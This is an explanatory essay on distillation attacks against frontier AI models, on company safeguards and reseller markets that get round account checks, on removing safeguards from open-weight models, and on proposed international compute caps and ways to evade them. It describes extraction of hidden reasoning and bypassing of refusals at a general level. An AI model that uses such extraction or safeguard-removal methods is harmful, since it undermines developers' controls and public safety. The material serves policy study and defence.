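On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the reasoning that distillers extracted by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the safeguards wrongly blocked fewer than one request in a thousand. The estimated reduction depends on Anthropic recognising extraction. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* adds that the company expects it and the distillers to keep adapting to each other indefinitely,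 and that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports the company's own tests, in which automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. For a distiller making 3 million attempts a day, about Alibaba's peak rate of exchanges, this would cut daily successes from 1.6 million to 6,000. OpenAI would also be closing the distiller's accounts. It was already taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

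Another defence makes a model's answers less useful for training other models, much as the signal on the *Toy Story* disc spoiled home recordings. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) alters a model's written reasoning in this way. On two sets of mathematics problems, student models trained on the altered reasoning did significantly worse than those trained on ordinary reasoning, although the teacher model was equally accurate in both cases.

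The distillers can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable 5's hacking abilities after the safeguards spoiled its results, then switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's models after Anthropic tightened its defences. If so, a 99% reduction at one company may mean a much smaller reduction overall.

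Offering a model through cloud companies leaves another gap. Amazon, for example, gives its customers access to Claude and promises not to share their questions or the answers with Anthropic, the model's developer. This protects customers' privacy, but it may also prevent Anthropic from noticing that one distiller has spread its requests over several services.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a black market for getting around account checks. Resellers supply Chinese customers with foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and even travel to poor countries to recruit people to complete the checks in person. Some customers pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because resellers also sell records of customers' conversations to AI developers. Most customers are students, programmers and others who just want to use the model, so they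 would keep the resellers in business even if no one distilled it.

Uren expects government action to have little effect unless it targets particular companies, which the US government has been reluctant to do because it fears damaging relations with China. In June 2026 the administration was reportedly about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back. Uren wrote this before the October safeguards, and AI companies may have more success making answers less useful than trying to identify every customer.

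These measures also make things harder for lawful customers. They can no longer read a model's full reasoning to help them find out why it made a mistake. Anthropic tells developers that changing an earlier part of a conversation may now cause the service to drop the model's saved reasoning. Until developers update their programs, they may have to pay for the model to write more text.

### Contracts, copyright and safety testers

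The companies have mostly fought distillers with bans and lobbying rather than lawsuits. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that the three leading American companies treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service, which makes it a contractual matter. A compliance specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a lawsuit. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April 2026 would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that do it.

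Anti-circumvention law helped film studios a great deal, but it may be of little use to AI developers. Section 1201 covers only copyrighted works, which American courts say must have a human author. Reasoning that a model writes by itself may not qualify, and no court has settled whether model weights do.

The same law has worried people who test AI models for dangerous behaviour, because the purpose of a test is often to get past a safeguard. When they sought an exemption in 2024, the Copyright Office attributed their difficulties mainly to terms of service and closed accounts. That was probably right, but independent testers still depend on the companies' permission. Measures against distillers could make this worse, because testers may also send thousands of similar requests that look suspicious. Companies can reduce the problem by approving testers in advance, but they then choose who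 examines their products.

### Do safeguards survive in an open-weight model?

Server-side controls do not apply to a downloaded model. The person running it has no account to lose and can leave out the separate classifiers. The model's tendency to refuse requests is part of the weights, which the user can also change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, says that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall the models.

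Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive tampering. In a 2025 conference paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues re-examined two such methods and found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail. A developer's report that a safeguard survived tampering may therefore hold only for the particular test used.

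Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1% and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The models withstood attempts to teach them the missing subject with up to 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could.

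These were small models, and they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. Filtering also works better for subjects that depend on specialised facts than for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming. OpenAI warns that a student model can acquire skills useful for cyberattacks from a teacher model's harmless answers about code. A developer couldn't filter out those answers without making the student model worse at programming.

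Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assumed that someone would remove the safeguards, so it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "high" risk level. This is a sensible test for any open release, but it can justify a release only while the model is too weak to do great harm.

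Some open models may already be past that point. The US government's AI testing centre judged Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, able to produce complete working attacks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, found the model's safeguards easy to bypass.

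### What secrecy buys

If the best closed models can do something dangerous, open ones will probably be able to do it within a year. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimated in December 2026 that China's best models, most of them open, scored about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier. In January, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

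Secrecy only partly explains this gap. There would be no gap if American companies published their weights, but its length depends on how quickly others can build comparable models themselves. 80,000 Hours says the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so export controls on chips probably lengthen the gap, while distillation shortens it. The gap also varies with the test. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles.

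A six-month lead is valuable to an AI company that replaces its best model several times a year, much as twelve weeks without a crack is to a games publisher. The delay is less valuable for public safety, because a model that can break into computers is as dangerous in its seventh month as in its first unless someone has used the time to fix the flaws it exploits. In June 2026, while the export order was still in force, officials let a small group of American security firms use Mythos 5. The delay protects the public if such firms find and fix enough flaws before an open model can exploit them. Defences against biological weapons take much longer to build than a software patch, so the same delay helps less against them.

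### Should developers release weights?

Anyone who relied on Fable 5 lost access to it in one evening. Neither a government nor a developer can cut off people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. This is a good reason for a foreign hospital or ministry to prefer such a model, even if it is six months behind.

Open weights also protect users from the company that made the model. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude in ten days, including internal code and passwords from large Chinese companies. A customer who had downloaded Kimi's weights and run the model herself would not have sent Moonshot her data. Researchers can examine an open model's inner workings and test it without an account that someone might close. Smaller developers can build on open models, as large ones do. Lambert points out that Nvidia's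 latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release more open models.

The case against releasing a model's weights is that the developer can no longer block a new jailbreak, close an account or notice that somebody is planning an attack, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. Unlike a teenager who installs Linux to avoid an age check, one person with a sufficiently dangerous model could harm a great many others. The LLaMA leak seems to have done little damage, mostly because the model wasn't capable enough to do much.

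Supporters of release reply that a developer should be judged by the harm its model adds. If people can already download something equally capable, withholding another model achieves little. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models and concluded that it did not substantially extend what open models could do in biology. The argument is sound for any single release, but if every developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last one, each release will pass the test while the danger keeps growing. A fixed limit on how capable an open model may be would prevent this, but most of the best open models come from companies in China, which an American limit would not bind.

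## Proposals to cap AI training worldwide

One country's limits don't bind developers elsewhere, so some researchers want a worldwide agreement capping the compute used to train any one AI model. They measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. This is the widest restriction on computing that anyone has worked out in detail, although most people's computers are far too slow to reach the cap.

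### MIRI's draft treaty

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a treaty to postpone it, perhaps for decades. The treaty sets three limits:

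- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who wants to use more than 10²² FLOP needs permission, and may use only training methods on an approved list.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much compute as the first limit allows, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

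Enforcement would work roughly like this:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, moves it to a declared site and gives the treaty organisation a register of locations and serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
2. Inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Moving chips later takes 14 days' notice and approval.
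3. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic show what the chips are doing. If nobody can check a group of chips well enough, its owner has to switch it off.
4. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer shows inspectors the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve it in writing.

Chips that run only with a licence could eventually replace some of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues don't think existing chips are secure enough. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from members. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by unspecified means.

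### What owners of ordinary hardware could still do

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set limits: MIRI's treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table converts their limits on computing speed into an equivalent number of H100s.

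| Proposal | Training ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Hardware under licence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | More than 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | More than about 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | More than about 1,000 H100s |

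Even the strictest of these proposals would not restrict home computers. MIRI's limit is equivalent to sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes, so a hobbyist could own 53 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. The miner with nearly thirty limited RTX 3060s would have been well within the limit. A university department with three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed it, and might have to move them to a declared site and use them remotely.

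A cap on the size of AI training doesn't require software on the owner's machine that checks programs, so it is much less intrusive than most restrictions on computers. But MIRI's proposed treaty would also restrict research. Member countries would have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and from designing better AI chips. These rules would affect even a student working on an ordinary laptop.

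### What the laboratories are asking for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 staff at the leading AI companies made a milder request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together (text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

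In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He said that pacing did not mean halting training. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he thought a global agreement to pause "unlikely", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to keep advanced chips from China in the meantime.

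On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed shared limits until they can better monitor and understand their models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not say what the first limit should be. He would base it partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity.

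One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute cap is that a developer can't get under it by finding a way to train the same model with less compute. But someone has to test the model to apply the limit, so it doesn't help find secret projects. Further training can also make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

A week later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, although smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI's leaders responded by suggesting flexible limits on how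 far a superintelligence could surpass people.

Other plans would restrict how companies allocate their chips. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) describes proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures that would often limit research to less than 20% of computing power. All of these plans would bind a handful of companies and would not restrict owners of ordinary computers. Those companies could also benefit if smaller rivals found the rules harder to meet.

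### Large data centres are hard to hide

Defenders of a cap start from the amount of hardware a large training run needs. An H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, roughly 40% of its top speed with 16-bit numbers. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take more than nine months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips alone would cost about $300 million and draw about 10 megawatts.

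Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most data centres of this size from satellite pictures, because the cooling equipment is far larger than such a building would normally need. One detection program found every example above 10 megawatts but missed those below. A centre with 1,000 H100 chips uses the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

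The supply of new chips is easier to watch because nearly all of them depend on TSMC's factories and only three companies make the fast memory they use. In the worst case, governments could halt production. They could also cut power to any declared data centre whose owner broke the rules.

The proposals are weakest on chips that people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They think researchers could trace many of the others too, but roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a government deliberately hid it. Koopmanschap reached this assessment despite having helped write one of the treaty proposals.

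### What cheaper training does to a cap

A fixed cap becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it will take 10²⁶ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years. The table compares this with faster rates, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

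| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after three years | Work for one chip | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 7,900 years | 495 years | 7.9 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 290 years | 18 years | 3.5 months |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 37 years | 2.3 years | 13 days |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 13 days | 20 hours | 19 minutes |

At the threefold rate, MIRI's treaty would still ban this training run after three years, and 16 unregistered chips would be much too slow for it. But a hidden site with 1,000 chips, which satellites probably couldn't identify, could finish it in under four months. At the sixfold rate, the run would be legal with permission. At the sixtyfold rate, anyone with 16 H100s could do it in a day without telling anyone.

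Training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, could cut all these times by up to half. The table also doesn't account for improvements in the chips, which the treaty is meant to stop.

### How fast is training getting cheaper?

The threefold figure has the most evidence. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction per year. At those rates, the run in the example could take between 6.8 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years.

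Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, combined many tests of ability and estimated roughly sixfold a year. Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's treaty, tentatively suggested in December 2025 that the compute needed to catch up with existing models might be falling sixtyfold a year.

Extending any of these rates several years ahead would be unwise because progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design that language models now use, brought as much progress as about two years of ordinary improvement. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that most past gains had appeared only in large training runs, while small models improved much more slowly. If that continues, somebody hiding a small group of chips will benefit less than the averages suggest. A cap would probably also slow the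 gains, because researchers need compute to test new methods.

The sixtyfold figure is also limited because small models often improve quickly through distillation, which helps them catch up with an existing model but not necessarily surpass it. A cap meant to prevent superintelligence could therefore remain effective for some time even if small models catch up rapidly. The faster rates are much more damaging to a cap meant to keep today's most dangerous hacking abilities from spreading.

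### Training over the internet

A developer could also try to avoid detection by dividing a training run among many small sites. This is normally very slow because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers showed, using small models, that eight groups of chips could work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. This cut communication about 500-fold with no loss of quality.

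Others have since used similar methods on a larger scale. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B reported training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is nearly half of MIRI's absolute limit and 48 times the level at which developers would need permission.

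These projects are good evidence that training no longer requires a single large building, but weaker evidence that people could defeat a cap with ordinary computers, since the participants mostly used data-centre chips and recruited each other openly. Covenant-72B also used only about 1/200 of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

In 2023 the magazine Asterisk estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on laptops would take about 10,000 MacBook Pros running for a month. The laptops would have cost $24 million, while training the model on suitable chips cost less than $1 million. The magazine called the laptop approach infeasible at the time.

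MIRI's proposed treaty would count chips that work together as one group wherever they are, and would ban research on methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites. Training spread this way would be illegal, but inspectors would have to find it through informants, payments and internet traffic.

### Property, speech and the right to compute

The United States could join such a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present voted for it, and Congress would have to pass laws to carry it out. The Supreme Court has held that a treaty can't override constitutional rights. The Court can also narrowly interpret laws that carry out treaties. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to apply the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention to a woman who had spread chemicals on a rival's door handle. Scher and colleagues cite that law as a precedent for their treaty.

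The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Scher and colleagues accept that it might have to buy some chips. Owners of large data centres could keep their chips, subject to inspection. They would probably sue over lost profits, but American courts are less likely to order compensation when a rule only limits how people use their property.

Inspections raise questions about searches and trade secrets. Nuclear power stations already have resident government inspectors, so data centres could probably have them too. Searching homes for gaming cards would be much harder to justify. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who the inspectors would be and how they would protect what they learned. Companies would be especially reluctant to show their training code to a Chinese official.

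The research ban is legally the weakest part. Courts have accepted that source code can be speech, and papers and lectures plainly are. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government dropped its best-known case, which was against a magazine that planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb.

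Some states have passed laws to protect computing. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, covers the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. The state may restrict either one only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Legislators in several other states have proposed similar laws. Such a law can stop a state from imposing its own cap, but it can't stop Congress, because federal law overrides state law. A training run that Congress had banned would also no longer count as a lawful purpose.

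The political argument behind these laws is stronger than their legal effect. People use computers to write, study and earn a living, so it is reasonable to make the government justify each restriction before it takes effect. A limit of 16 H100s would restrict most people very little today, but the danger is that officials would have to keep lowering it.

### Buying time or restricting research

Defenders can reply that a cap may be useful even if it eventually fails. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making models safer. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would stay above MIRI's absolute limit for about four years at the threefold rate, two and a half years at the sixfold rate, and about thirteen months at the sixtyfold rate.

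Negotiations could take longer than that. Bernabei and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded eleven years after the United States first proposed international control of nuclear material. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, it would fall about 177,000-fold in eleven years.

The governments concerned don't seem close to starting, either. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026), and Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit with China might not be achievable. Voters may be more willing. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

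Officials could prolong a halt by continuing to lower the cap. *Keep the Future Human* would allow an international agency to do this. But at the threefold rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 in two and a half years, and the cap would then have to cover gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their reasons for restricting research as well.

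A research ban could be useful without stopping everyone. By one estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and most of them want legal jobs and recognition for their work. Ending the funding and publication of such research would probably slow it a great deal. But a secret laboratory could continue, and a leaked method would be as easy to copy as PGP was.

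AI systems may also be taking over some of the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty in 2025, they thought that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later Amodei wrote that progress had become much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build newer AI. If so, inspectors would also have to check how people use finished models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.
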